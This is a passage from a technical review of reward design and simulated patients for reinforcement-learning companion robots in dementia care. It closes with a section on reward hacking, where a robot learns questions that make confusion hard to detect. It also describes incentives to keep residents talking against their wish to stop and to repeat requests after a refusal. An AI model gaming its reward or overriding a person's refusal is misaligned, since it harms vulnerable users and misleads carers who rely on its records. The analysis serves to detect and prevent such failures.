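| Irrelevant answer after any other action | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Relevant answer to a hard question | 3 | 10 |
| Relevant answer to a moderately hard question | 2 | 2 |
| Relevant answer after any other action | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the robot asks a hard question, and the woman gives a relevant answer but becomes upset and confused. Under the second table, the turn scores 10 − 3 − 2.5 = 4.5. If she had calmly answered an easy question without getting confused, the turn would have scored 0.75 + 1 + 2 = 3.75. The next table gives more examples.

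| The person after the robot's action | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, not confused, answers a hard question | 7 | 14 |
| Calm, not confused, answers an easy question | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Happy, not confused, silent | 2 | 2 |
| Upset, not confused, answers a hard question | 2 | 9 |
| Upset and confused, answers a hard question | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Upset and confused, silent | −7.5 | −7.5 |

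In the second table, a distressed answer scores higher than a pleasant chat and more than twice as high as happy silence. Answering a hard question adds 12 points compared with staying silent, while mood and confusion together can change the score by at most 9.5. In the first table, an answer to a hard question is worth only 5 points more than silence, but a woman who answers while upset still gets the same score as one who sits happily with the photograph.

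Yuan and colleagues describe the second table as the more aggressive one, with much more weight on talk than on mood or confusion. They give reasons for penalising bad moods and confusion, but not for the particular numbers.

### What the robot learned from each table

Although the second table gave 4.5 points for a distressed answer, it did not produce a robot that pushed upset people in the simulation. Under both tables, the robot comforted someone who was silent and upset. The two learned policies differed in only three of the 18 states. In two of these, the person had just given a relevant answer and was neither upset nor confused. The robot trained with the first table then asked an easy question if her mood was neutral and a moderately hard one if she was cheerful, while the robot trained with the second asked a hard question in both cases. In the third state, she was silent, neutral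 and confused.

The restraint comes partly from the simulated person, who is less likely to give relevant answers when upset or confused, but some real people keep answering when they are upset. Suppose a woman is upset but not confused, and comforting her gets a relevant reply 90% of the time and lifts her mood to neutral half the time. A hard question leaves her upset and gets either a relevant answer or silence. Counting only the next turn, comforting her scores about 1.5 points. Under the first table, the hard question beats that only if she would answer it at least 90% of the time, but under the second, 37% is enough. Later turns would probably raise both thresholds, because a woman who has calmed down is more likely to answer. But the second table leaves far less room for error with someone who talks when she is anxious.

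The robot is cautious in the printed session, which used the first table. Of the 51 actions listed, 35 are easy questions, 10 are moderately hard ones and none are hard. The simulated person is upset once, and the robot comforts them. Applying that table to each turn gives a total of about 158 points.

In both cases, the robot's preferred policy was still changing in the last 600 training sessions, so the team took the five policies that came up most often, ran each through 1,000 more simulated sessions and kept the one with the highest return. Several policies may therefore score almost equally well. If so, the reward gives little basis for choosing between, say, repeating a question and explaining it, though a carer might have a clear view about which a particular person prefers.

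### Charging the offer to the action before it

In ordinary Q-learning, the program adjusts its estimate for the action it has just taken. This doesn't work well for the offer, because the robot never decides whether to make it. If the result of the offer changed only the estimate for the offer, the robot could keep asking a confused woman hard questions and never learn that they make her leave.

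Yuan and colleagues therefore charge the result to the action just before the offer:

$$Q_{\text{before}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\left(r_{\text{offer}} + \gamma\,V_{\text{after}}\right)$$

$Q_{\text{before}}$ is the estimate for the action before the offer, $r_{\text{offer}}$ is the score for the offer turn, and $V_{\text{after}}$ is the best estimate available in the state that follows the person's choice. The part in brackets is the target, and each update moves the estimate 5% of the way towards it (α = 0.05). The discount factor γ is again 0.95.

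Suppose the robot asks a hard question when she is already confused, and the table's estimate for doing so is 50 points. She stays confused, so the robot makes its offer. If she picks a new photograph, the turn scores 1 (silent, neutral, not confused). If the estimate for a fresh start is also 50, the new target is 1 + 0.95 × 50 = 48.5, and the estimate for asking the hard question falls by less than 0.1. If she stops, no later turns can add points. Taking the score for that turn as zero, the target is 0 and the estimate falls by 2.5, more than thirty times as much. After enough stops, the estimate for asking a hard question will fall below those for comforting or explaining.

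This study has no separate penalty for stopping. The robot loses only the points it would have earned if she had stayed. That assumes the program values everything after a stop at zero, which is standard practice, though the printed algorithm doesn't specify it. (Anyone reimplementing the method should also note that the text numbers the actions from one and the algorithm from zero, so action 6 is comforting in the text and the offer in the algorithm.)

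The penalty can fall on the wrong action. If a hard question confuses a resident, the robot explains, and she is still confused and stops, the whole penalty goes to the explanation. The robot lowers its estimate of the hard question's value only later, as it learns lower values for the confused states that follow. This delay is not a problem over thousands of simulated sessions, but with one resident over a few weeks, the robot might learn to stop explaining before it learns to avoid the questions that confuse her.

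### Two hundred points for leaving

*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* keeps the first table and adds an explicit stop penalty:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{mood}} + r_{\text{confusion}} + \eta + \delta\,[\text{new photograph}] - 200\,[\text{early stop}] + 15\,[\text{finished}]$$

Each bracket is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The constant η is zero by default. The bonus for moving to a new photograph is δ, and the paper gives no value for it. "Finished" means that the session reached 50 turns or got through all the photographs.

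Fifty turns of calm, easy talk earn 50 × 3.75 = 187.5 points from the turn scores, less than the 200-point penalty for stopping early. The printed session from the earlier study earned even less, about 158 points. Suppose a real woman chats pleasantly for 49 turns and then stops to have her tea. Her session scores 183.75 − 200 = −16.25. If the robot keeps her talking for one more turn, the session scores 202.5, including 15 points for finishing, so the last turn raises the score by almost 219 points. The study would class her pleasant 49-turn chat as undesirable, as it does any session below 50 points.

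Discounting makes the comparison more worrying. Each turn on which she is silent, upset and confused scores −7.5. Even if every turn were like this forever, the discounted total would be only −7.5 / 0.05 = −150, which is better for the robot than losing 200 now.

There is a reasonable case for some penalty. In the simulation, a person can stop only after two bad turns in a row, so stopping is a sign of distress. The robot can't withhold the offer, so it can avoid the penalty only by preventing those two bad turns. A penalty also makes a stop more noticeable in training. In the example above, a stop would lower the estimate by 12.5 points instead of 2.5.

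The penalty for leaving also fixes a real fault, because without it the robot could improve its score by upsetting some people until they left. Someone who is usually silent, neutral and confused earns the robot −3.5 points a turn, or about −70 over a long session with discounting. A penalty of more than 70 points would remove the incentive to make her leave.

Outside the simulation, people leave because lunch is ready, a visitor has come, or they have had enough, as is their right. The score treats all of these as failures. It also penalises distress twice, because the bad turns before the person stopped have already lost points. And a real robot may have ways to keep someone from leaving that the simulated one lacked, such as bringing out another photograph when they say they are tired.

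The study also tests a version in which a language model generates the robot's replies. This version drops the offer, which was the only safeguard in the original design that let the person decide. The system prompt lists "GiveChoice" as an action, but the fixed policy never selects it in any of the 18 states, and the prompt doesn't include the rule about two bad turns. The prompt's template for the offer has blanks for two options and doesn't mention stopping.

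It is also unclear which action is penalised in training. The printed algorithm specifies only an update to the estimate for the current state and action. Taken literally, this would apply the 200-point penalty to the offer and not to the action that led to it. The code may still use the 2021 rule, but anyone building on the study should check.

On these numbers, 200 points is hard to defend. A gentler option is to treat her stopping, in training, as a request for a new photograph. The robot would then gain little by driving her away or by keeping her, and it would still be penalised for the bad turns. Staff could record stops separately and ask why they happened.

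### Limits instead of weights

If the reward includes a weighted penalty for distress, the reward for enough talk can outweigh that penalty. Some methods set a limit on distress instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes limits on the average, on the probability of a bad outcome, and on every individual state.

With a limit on the average, a designer might allow the person to be upset in no more than 5% of turns. The training program raises the penalty for upset while the robot exceeds this limit and lowers it when the robot is well below, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether the penalty should be 3 points or 10. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and builds a robot's whole task from limits, to avoid tuning reward weights by hand. It concerns robots in general, but a version for a companion robot might require a relevant answer at least once every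 few turns and cap the share of turns in which the person is upset.

However, the 5% limit is an average, so the robot would still meet it if five residents in a hundred were upset on every turn and the rest never were. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that average limits are unsuitable where no violation is acceptable. It also found that existing methods held to a strict limit either broke it or achieved very little of the task.

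A strict limit on distress would be impossible to meet, because people with dementia get upset for many reasons unrelated to the robot. It would be more practical to limit the robot's actions by forbidding moderately hard and hard questions in the 12 states in which the person is upset or confused. The policy printed in the causal-learning study already avoids these questions in all 12 states, so the rule would matter mainly during learning, when one action in ten is random and a third of those random actions would be moderately hard or hard questions. The rule wouldn't prevent the first hard question from upsetting the person, and if the robot wrongly detected confusion, a capable person would get only easy questions.

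The best evidence on setting limits for AI in dementia care comes from Song and colleagues, who trained a language model in conversations with simulated people with dementia. Another language model checked each conversation for serious faults, such as endorsing something unsafe or coercing a person who was becoming more upset. A conversation with such a fault received a fixed negative score, however good the rest was. On its own, this penalty cut the share of conversations with serious faults from 7.6% to 2.8% and slightly lowered the rating for quality of care, from 0.74 to 0.72. When added to a version with the team's other two improvements, it cut the share from 6.8% to 2.1%, and quality stayed at 0.82.

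So a limit need not make a carer model overcautious, at least with simulated people and a language model as judge. But 2.1% still means a violation in about one conversation in fifty. The veto applies during training and makes violations rarer, while a rule that blocks an action when the system is in use can prevent it entirely. Large penalties have the same weakness as the veto, and *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which penalises unsafe choices in emotional-support conversations, acknowledges that a finite penalty gives no guarantee in the worst case.

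A limit also has to suit the range of possible scores. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) sets the reward for a reply to zero if it fails a critical safety check, such as one for toxicity. This works because no reply in that system can score below zero. The reminiscence robot's scores go as low as −7.5, so the same rule could raise a bad turn's score to zero.

Song and colleagues also score the change in distress instead of its level, so that the carer model doesn't lose points for distress that began before it arrived. This is fairer, but it doesn't measure how long distress lasts. Without discounting, if the person is calm at the start, upset from the second turn to the forty-ninth, and calm again at the end, the changes add up to zero, the same total as if she had been calm throughout. The reminiscence robot's method would deduct 3 points for each of those 48 turns.

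### Rewarding the therapist's method

Another approach is to score the robot's conduct instead of the person's reaction. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Comfort*, did this for group cognitive stimulation, using a list of 18 principles from the therapy. Before it replies, their system estimates how the person is doing, picks the principles that fit and plans what to say. It then writes four possible replies, and a language model scores each one:

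$$R = 4.5 \times \text{strategy} + 3.5 \times \text{safety} + 2.0 \times \text{empathy}$$

The strategy score measures how well the reply applies the chosen principles, and the empathy score measures how well it fits the person's feelings. The yes-or-no safety score penalises replies the therapy rules out, such as aggressively correcting a delusion. The system says the reply with the highest total. The team does not use this reward to train the model.

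In one test, a simulated 79-year-old retired chef with dementia refuses lunch because he believes his mother is waiting for him to cook. GPT-4o told him she wouldn't be waiting. Another model played along and said she would be having a nap. The new system acknowledged his worry and asked for his professional opinion of the soy sauce. The protocol distinguishes between these replies, whereas a reward for getting him to talk might not if he answered all three.

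This kind of reward suits the man with the boat photograph because his silence alone doesn't lower it. It also gives the robot less incentive to provoke an answer from someone who is upset.

The paper calls safety a constraint, but the formula includes it as a weighted term. If strategy and empathy each range from 0 to 1, together they can contribute 6.5 points, so an unsafe reply scores higher than a safe one whenever it gets over 3.5 more points on those two. Rejecting unsafe replies before adding up the scores would prevent this.

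The weights also made little difference in testing. The system scored 8.15 out of 10 for following the principles with equal weights and 8.12 with the chosen weights. Choosing among several replies mattered more in rare emergencies. In tests with five messages about self-harm, the full system replied safely to all five, the system without this selection step to two, and the same model with ordinary instructions to none. The researchers wrote these tests themselves, and five messages is a very small sample.

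How well a reply follows the principles is also hard to measure. Jiang and colleagues had two language models rate the replies, and the models' ratings on this measure correlated at only 0.27, the lowest of the five measures compared. The team warns against treating the results as evidence of clinical benefit. The system also took about 129 seconds per turn, compared with 10 seconds for the same model with ordinary instructions. A two-minute wait is too long for a conversation with someone with dementia, though running more of the steps in parallel could shorten it.

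A reward meant to make a model follow a protocol can measure something quite different, as an earlier system from an overlapping team shows. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Principle-Driven Adaptive Policy for Group Cognitive Stimulation Dialogue*, trained a language model partly on about 500 hours of real Cantonese therapy sessions. The reward depends on how closely a reply matches the wording and meaning of a reference reply, how varied its vocabulary is and whether it is formatted correctly. This teaches the model to sound like the therapist in the transcript. A therapist may have said "take your time" because somebody was struggling, but the reward doesn't measure whether anybody is struggling now.

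### Who should set the numbers

The reminiscence study ends with a plan to adjust the reward with professional facilitators and people with dementia, because one person may want comfort and another may want to exercise their memory. The 2025 study uses the first table unchanged. Two dementia nurse practitioners reviewed its map of which actions affect which states, but the paper doesn't report whether they were asked about the weights. *Care Providers’ Perspectives on the Design of Assistive Persuasive Behaviors* (2024) did ask carers for their views, but on how a robot might persuade older adults to take part in activities.

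Few carers could say how many points a robot should lose for a patient's bad mood, but they can compare two scenes. In the first, a woman answers a hard question about her late brother and ends up upset but not confused. In the second, she looks at his photograph happily and says nothing. If *x* is the score for a relevant answer to a hard question, the first scene scores *x* − 3 + 2 and the second scores 2. Someone who prefers the second scene therefore thinks *x* should be below 3. Its value is 3 in the first table and 10 in the second.

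A dozen comparisons like this would narrow the weights down considerably and show where carers disagree. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes that a program infer limits in a similar way, from examples of good and bad behaviour. Staff could supply the examples by marking conversations they would not want repeated.

People with mild dementia could make the same comparisons, perhaps with short films instead of written descriptions. In the later stages, the robot could follow a hard question with a simpler one, such as "Shall I ask you more, or shall we just look?", and a carer could note the person's choice. A man who was proud of his memory all his life may prefer hard questions even if they sometimes frustrate him, and a table of points agreed for the whole home would lead the robot to stop asking them.

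## Training on simulated patients and moving to real conversation

After a team sets the points for each outcome, a robot using Q-learning learns which actions earn them by trying them. The reminiscence robot trained on 45,000 simulated sessions (1,500 rounds of 30), which would take 123 years at one a day. The shopping-task robot trained on 180,000 simulated shopping trips (6,000 rounds of 30), which would take almost 500 years at the same rate.

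Old recordings can't replace these sessions. Pan and colleagues point out that a transcript contains only the turns that happened. If an interviewer asked a hard question and got silence, nobody can tell from the recording how the person would have answered an easier one. A learning program has to be able to ask the easier question too, so it needs a partner that can react to anything it tries.

### Tables, personas and language models

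The simplest simulated patient is a table of probabilities, as in *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* and the reminiscence study by Yuan and colleagues. It outputs a description of the patient's response, such as "silent, neutral, confused", rather than dialogue. It runs fast and anyone can read its assumptions, but how realistic it is depends on the probabilities its designers choose.

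Pan and colleagues planned to use real speech instead. They had transcripts from 12 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older adults, who described abstract pictures to a researcher for about two hours each, and recordings of 98 students doing a similar task with the robot Pepper. They also argue that a simulated partner needn't be realistic turn by turn, citing earlier work in which random behaviour within a set range trained a better policy. Varying the behaviour stops a robot from tuning itself to one invented person, but it won't help if real people react in ways outside that range.

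A second approach starts from a persona, an invented individual with a few rated traits. In *Learning Robot Policies Using a High-Level Abstraction Persona-Behaviour Simulator*, Andriella, Torras and Alenyà rated each persona's memory, attention span, reactivity and hearing from 1 to 5. Doctors and carers who specialise in dementia helped choose these traits. The simulator calculated how likely each persona was to make the right move in a game of sorting five tokens, though it did not yet use the hearing score.

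The robot learned sensible habits with all four personas. It told Paul, who is 85 and has severe dementia, the right token about 35% of the time and handed it to him almost as often. With Rachel, who is 81 and has no impairment, it mostly announced her turn. Paul finished the game in fewer attempts with learned help than with random help, but the number of attempts barely changed for Rachel or for Ben, who has mild dementia. The results show that the robot can recover the traits its designers gave the personas, but not whether a real man with Paul's scores would play like him. The plan was to involve real people only afterwards, to fine-tune the policy.

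*Personalized and Adaptive Cognitive Human-Robot Interaction with a Novel Fuzzy Logic Control* (Munster, 2023), a master's thesis, also used simulated patients. Its robot asks the person to score eight emotions, from excitement to anger, and computes the reward from the answers. Asking is more respectful than guessing the person's mood. But a simulated patient can answer repeatedly without tiring or forgetting the question, which someone with moderate dementia probably couldn't do. The only people involved were 20 survey respondents without dementia, whose preferences Munster used to set and check how the robot adapts its manner to a user's personality.

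The newest simulated patients are language models, which produce words and described gestures as well as states. In *DemMA*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one that covers nine types and stages of dementia. Several language-model programs together wrote 2,709 short conversations. One program determined what the invented person could remember, another planned the conversation, and others wrote the lines, added gestures and checked the result. The team then trained a single smaller model on these conversations. The conversations used no real person's speech, though three or four dementia experts (the paper gives both numbers) reviewed them.

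Five other experts rated the finished model's fidelity at 3.7 out of 5. Three language models rated the same qualities and gave it between 4.15 and 4.29. Song and colleagues conclude that language models can rank simulators but overrate them, especially the good ones. The experts gave both Alzheimer's versions 3.0 for authenticity, the lowest score among the nine versions. The comparisons were with weaker simulators, so they can't show how close the best one comes to a real conversation.

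The synthetic conversations are also gloomy. Frowns make up 37% of the facial expressions in them and smiles under 6%. That may suit training carers for difficult moments, but a companion robot trained on these simulated patients would get little practice with people who are enjoying themselves.

In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026), 14 people played the carer while gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, played someone with Alzheimer's disease brushing their teeth, taking medicines or eating a meal. Over 18 sessions, the participants rated 112 turns for realism, and the average stayed between about 3.5 and 4 out of 5. All but one of the participants had some formal training in dementia, but half had no role in dementia care.

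Their comments are more useful than the average rating. In nine of the 20 turns that drew a comment, the simulated patient did something implausible for the task, such as planning a meal several steps ahead. Four turns contradicted the setting, for example by having a resident keep her own medicines in a home where staff would lock them away, and these got the lowest ratings. In five, the patient was too compliant.

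Simulated patients who comply too readily are a minor flaw in a tool for training carers, who will soon meet real refusals, but a worse one in a program that trains a robot by reward. If the simulated patient gives in whenever the robot asks again, the robot is rewarded for asking again and will do the same with real patients who meant their first refusal.

### Help with the shopping

The shopping-task study by Yuan and colleagues combines a table with a language model. The simulated person has mild or moderate dementia and must pick out three items on a shopping list, then choose the right cash. At any moment the person may be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, in any combination, which makes 16 states. The robot can give no help, encourage ("Keep at it"), give a cue ("Is there anything missing?") or give a direct instruction ("Check the recipe again"). These four options come from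 a scale that occupational therapists use to judge how much help a person needs.

The table below gives the chance that a problem is present on the next turn. It leaves out some smaller effects, such as confusion making anger more likely.

| Problem now, and on the next turn | No help | Encouragement | Cue | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused, still confused | 99% | 99% | 60% | 5% |
| Forgetful, still forgetful | 99% | 99% | 40% | 5% |
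| Angry, still angry | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Disengaged, still disengaged | 99% | 5% | 99% | 99% |
| Not confused, becomes confused | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Not forgetful, becomes forgetful | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Not angry, becomes angry | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Not disengaged, becomes disengaged | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The simulated patient almost never recovers from confusion without help. If the robot waits ten turns, there is a 90% chance that she stays confused throughout, while a single instruction clears up the confusion 95% of the time. The researchers based these numbers on qualitative observations of people with dementia and acknowledge that they are simplifications. But a real shopper who loses her place will sometimes look at the list again and carry on, and a robot trained on these numbers cannot learn that waiting can work.

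The reward is meant to make the robot keep the person in good spirits and give no more help than needed. The robot loses 5 points for each turn in which the person is angry and 1 for each of the other problems. It earns 50 points for a completed step and 20 for a completed task, and loses 10 if the person fails a step five times and has to skip it. It also loses a point for every turn and every extra try. For help, it loses 1 point for encouragement, 3 for a cue and 5 for an instruction, deducted when the step is completed.

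After training, the robot averaged about 140 points, twice as many as a robot that chose at random. It encouraged the person in every state that included anger, and gave instructions when the person was both forgetful and confused. When the person had no problem, the best policy was to give a cue, so the robot asked whether she had forgotten anything.

The numbers in the table explain why. A step counts as complete when none of the four problems is present. If she starts with none and the robot gives no help, the chance that she still has none on the next turn is

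$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 \times 0.8 \approx 37\%$$

A cue prevents confusion and forgetfulness from starting, so the chance of completing the step is 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. The expected score for completing it is about 36 points (0.76 × 47) with a cue, 34 with an instruction, 24 with encouragement and 19 (0.37 × 50) if the robot says nothing. Yuan and colleagues tested policies with each kind of help in this state, and the average returns followed the same order: 144.3 for the cue, 139.2 for the instruction and 133.5 for encouragement.

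A designer who wanted the robot to keep quiet could raise the penalty for giving a cue, but it would have to go from 3 points to over 25. Changing the table is also hard. Even if a cue only lowered the risks of confusion and forgetfulness from 30% to 25% each, its expected score would be about 20, still slightly better than silence. The robot would stay quiet only if cues had almost no effect, or if the table included the chance that an unwanted question would distract someone who was doing fine, which it doesn't.

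This robot would speak even when it chose "no assistance," because a language model turns each choice into words and its system prompt defines that choice as stating the task.

The published numbers don't easily explain why the policy has the robot give a cue when the person is confused but has no other problem. Based on the table, with the smaller effects included, an instruction would leave the person free of all four problems about 64% of the time, compared with 27% for a cue, and the robot loses only 2 fewer points by giving the cue. The researchers attribute such differences to variation in how people respond. The code may also use different numbers from the paper, which would be worth checking before building on the study.

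One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o received the simulated person's true state, such as "disengaged, nothing else", and described someone looking down at the table and trailing off in mid-sentence. A second copy inferred the state from that description, and a third wrote the robot's reply. A model may recognise forgetfulness more easily in text by a similar model than in a real person's half-finished remark, so the simulation probably overstates how well the robot perceives a person's state. It also doesn't use a microphone, so it leaves out all the speech errors described earlier.

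The two copies had different definitions of confusion. The writer's instructions described it as misunderstanding instructions or mixing up steps, and listed frustration under anger. The judge's instructions defined confusion as "observable frustration". The judge could therefore classify a person as confused when the writer had portrayed her as angry, and she would get a cue instead of the encouragement that the policy prescribes for anger.

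The paper reports one clear mistake, in which the judge marked the simulated person as forgetful when she asked what to do next, as anybody might at the start of a new task. The simulator holds the true state at every turn, so the team could have counted how often the judge was wrong, but the paper gives examples and no error rate. The researchers, who have backgrounds in dementia care, found the conversations reasonable. They acknowledge that this was only their own observation and that a higher return may not mean better care. They plan to have care experts assess the conversations and to let people with Alzheimer's disease try the robot.

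### Cause and effect inside a simulator

*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* tries to reduce trial and error. It reuses the simulated patient from the reminiscence study but gives the robot a guide to which actions help in which states.

The researchers made the guide by letting a robot act at random on the simulated patient and recording every turn. One program used the records to draw a diagram of what influences what, with arrows from the robot's action and the patient's current state to the patient's next state. Another estimated how much each action raises or lowers the reward in each state, compared with asking an easy question. During training, the robot sometimes followed the guide and sometimes took the action with the highest value in its Q-learning table, and one time in ten it acted at random. In the most successful version,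 it followed the guide 70% of the time at the start and 20% by the end.

The guided robot learned faster, but with enough training ordinary Q-learning reached about the same scores. When the researchers left the guide on for the final tests, ordinary Q-learning did best. They recommend using the guide for training and dropping it afterwards. In the paper's abstract, they describe the causal method more favorably, as earning higher rewards than ordinary Q-learning.

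Faster learning is worth having if it spares real people some of the trial and error, but the guide that speeds it up first needs data from randomly chosen actions. The paper's table of effects counts about 9,300 turns in which the robot randomly chose to repeat, explain or comfort. Collecting that many with a real person would take at least 185 full sessions before the faster training could begin.

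The researchers also treat session length as a sign of success. As measures of persistence, they report the average number of turns and the share of sessions that lasted at least 40 of the maximum 50 turns. This makes some sense in the simulator, where the person can leave early only after two bad turns in a row, so a long session means she was rarely upset or confused for long. A long session with a real resident is weaker evidence of success, because she may stay for all 50 turns out of politeness.

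A more basic problem is that the guide reflects the assumptions built into the simulator. It estimates that explaining raises the score by 3.9 to 4.7 points in all nine states in which the person is confused. The reward for a turn rises by 4.5 points when confusion clears, so these estimates show that explanations usually clear up confusion in the simulator and easy questions seldom do. Whoever filled in the simulator's table had already decided that. If they had decided that long explanations make confused people worse, the same method would just as reliably have led to the conclusion that the robot shouldn't explain.

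The causal analysis produced an approximate copy of rules that were already written in a file. Such analysis is useful when nobody knows the rules that produced the data. The copy also contains errors. It shows comfort lowering the score by 6.4 to 6.9 points when someone is cheerful and not confused, which would mean that comfort usually spoils a good mood. For a person who has just given an irrelevant answer and isn't confused, the estimated effect of comfort is 1.180 points if she is upset, −2.743 if she is neutral and −6.666 if she is cheerful. Each step is exactly 3.923 points, and the same step appears in the other states. The program seems to have fitted a straight line through the three moods, which may be why a real benefit for upset people leads to an exaggerated harm for cheerful ones.

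Two dementia nurse practitioners reviewed the causal patterns, such as comfort or explanation helping a confused person, and confirmed that the patterns agreed with what is known about dementia care. They also suggested better ways to describe the person's state, which the researchers left for later. The review was sensible because it could have caught a causal link that made no clinical sense. But the policy depends on how often explaining helps a confused person, and the reviewers confirmed only that it plausibly can, which few people would deny. Observing 20 real explanations would give a better estimate of how often it helps.

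### The policy in the system prompt

The last part of the causal-learning study moves the policy into a language model, GPT-5, without further training. The system prompt tells the model to estimate the person's state on each turn, look up the action in a list of 18 numbers, and write at most two short sentences that carry it out. The model finds its place in the list with a formula:

$$\text{place} = 6 \times \text{answer} + 2 \times (\text{mood} + 1) + \text{confusion}$$

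The answer is 0 for none, 1 for irrelevant and 2 for relevant. Mood is −1, 0 or 1, from upset to cheerful, and confusion is 0 or 1. The list starts at place 0. Arranged by state, it looks like this:

| Last answer | Upset | Upset, confused | Neutral | Neutral, confused | Cheerful | Cheerful, confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Irrelevant | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
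| Relevant | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers stand for an easy question (0), a moderately hard question (1), a hard question (2), repeating (3), explaining (4), comforting (5) and offering a choice (6).

A woman who is silent, upset and confused is at position 6 × 0 + 2 × (−1 + 1) + 1 = 1. The entry there is 4, so the robot explains. A carer might well calm her before explaining anything.

Now suppose she is calm and says she would like to stop. The photograph shows a glacier, so her reply counts as an irrelevant answer from someone who is neutral and not confused. Her place is 6 × 1 + 2 × (0 + 1) + 0 = 8. The entry there is 0, so the robot asks her an easy question.

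The list contains no 6, so this version never offers the woman a choice. The system prompt also requires the model to always use the list and never invent an action. Letting her stop would therefore violate the prompt, though GPT-5 might still do it, because language models don't always follow instructions exactly.

The first two rows of the list also give the same response for silence and for an irrelevant answer, such as a woman ignoring the question to talk about her mother's coat. However, a separate rule requires the model to stay with a new topic before adding its question.

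In a conversation about a photograph of Glacier Bay in Alaska, GPT-5 sometimes marked the person as confused when they couldn't add to what they had already said, for instance when they struggled to describe the colour of the sky. The researchers would have expected it to mark them as disengaged or off the subject. They interpret this as a tendency to favour keeping the conversation going, which makes the exchange smoother and resembles human empathy but makes the model slightly less accurate at telling the states apart.

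Wrongly marking a patient as confused isn't always a minor mistake under this policy. It moves her one place along the list, which always leads to an explanation or a repetition. A calm patient gets an explanation instead of a new question and may not mind. But if she is upset because she can't find the word for the colour, the robot should comfort her, and the mistake makes it repeat the question that upset her.

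The system prompt requires the model to write down, on every turn, the state it has inferred and a short phrase of evidence for it. This feature is worth keeping because a carer reading the record could find "couldn't name the colour" beside "confused" and see what had gone wrong, which nobody could do from a table of values alone.

### Learning on a live person

People can try out a robot without training it. In *Cognitive Exercise for Persons with Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia* (2023), researchers tested a prototype of robot-led reminiscence with 12 participants to learn how well people would accept it. In a trial like this, a team can run a fixed policy with no random choices and use the results to check the simulator.

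The simulator might assume that an explanation clears up confusion 95% of the time, as an instruction does in the shopping task. If somebody who knows the woman watches 20 explanations and sees her recover after only ten of them, the assumption is wrong for her, because so few recoveries would be almost impossible at a true rate of 95%. A person needs to judge the confusion, since a faulty detector would make the results unreliable, but this check might take only a week or two.

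Learning during the conversation is much slower, and it means experimenting on the person. If the robot explores 10% of the time, about five of its choices in a 50-turn session are random. In the reminiscence design, one random choice in six is a hard question, which the policy in the system prompt never selects. A robot that otherwise followed that policy would ask at least one hard question in 57% of full sessions.

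The robot also learns little from five random turns. Suppose a woman is silent, neutral and confused in 5% of turns, or 2.5 turns a session. In that state, the robot would try any one alternative to its usual action, such as comforting her, about once every 24 sessions. At one session a day, 20 tries would take 16 months. Each try moves its estimate of the action's value 5% of the way towards the latest result, so after 20 tries the estimate would have moved only about 64% of the way from the simulator's value to hers. By then her illness would probably have changed the right value.

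The robot would learn much sooner that its usual action was failing, because it takes that action nearly every time. If explanations don't help her, the robot gives 20 of them in about nine days, and their value in the table falls. It then switches to the action ranked second in the table, but that ranking also comes from the simulator.

More exploration would speed this up. Andriella and colleagues let their robot act at random 40% of the time, which would mean 20 random turns in a 50-turn session. In a further simulation, they changed the persona's abilities partway through. A robot with a constant rate of exploration soon settled on certain kinds of help and didn't adapt properly. It adapted well only when they periodically made it explore heavily again. Dementia also changes people's abilities over time, so a robot that learned this way would have to keep returning to heavy exploration,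 when its behaviour is least reliable, for as long as the person used it.

A team can make exploration gentler by having the robot choose only between actions that a carer would be happy with in that state, such as explaining or repeating, or by letting it explore only when a member of staff is in the room. The team can also ask people who know the patient. A daughter might say that her mother usually finds the word if everyone keeps quiet for ten seconds. The reminiscence robot couldn't discover this by exploring, because waiting isn't one of its six actions.

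## How a reward for engagement is gamed, and how to test for it

A robot games its reward when it learns to raise its score without bringing about what the designers meant the score to measure, which many researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might learn something that improves its confusion score for a month while the woman it talks to stays as confused as ever. The robot doesn't have to intend this, because Q-learning raises the estimated value of any action that earns more points, whatever the reason for the points.

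*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a stand-in score "unhackable" if raising the score can never lower the true reward. Almost no score passes this test. When policies may include random choices, a score passes only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the score or the true reward is the same for every policy. A team therefore can't expect to write a score based on a person's talk or mood that is safe whatever the robot learns.

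*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is easier to test. Under this definition, a trained policy is reward hacking only if it scores lower on the true reward than a base policy. For a companion robot, the base policy could be a short list of gentle responses that carers have approved. This definition would miss a robot that hides a person's confusion without adding to it. Such behaviour is still worth detecting, because the robot will explain less often and staff who read its records will think the person understands.

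### Telling gaming from other faults

A robot can behave badly for other reasons, and they need different repairs.

| Fault | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly weighted reward | The robot correctly detects that a question upset someone, but her answer still earns more than a calm chat | Carers who see correctly labelled scenes rank them differently from the score |
| Sensor error | The detector flags a soft-voiced man as confused whatever the robot asks him | The error rate is about the same under the learned policy and the base policy |
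| Unrealistic simulator | The robot asks again after a refusal because simulated people gave in | The score drops when real people replace simulated ones |
| Reward gaming | The robot asks questions that make confusion hard to detect | The score rises, but carers' ratings of the same sessions don't |

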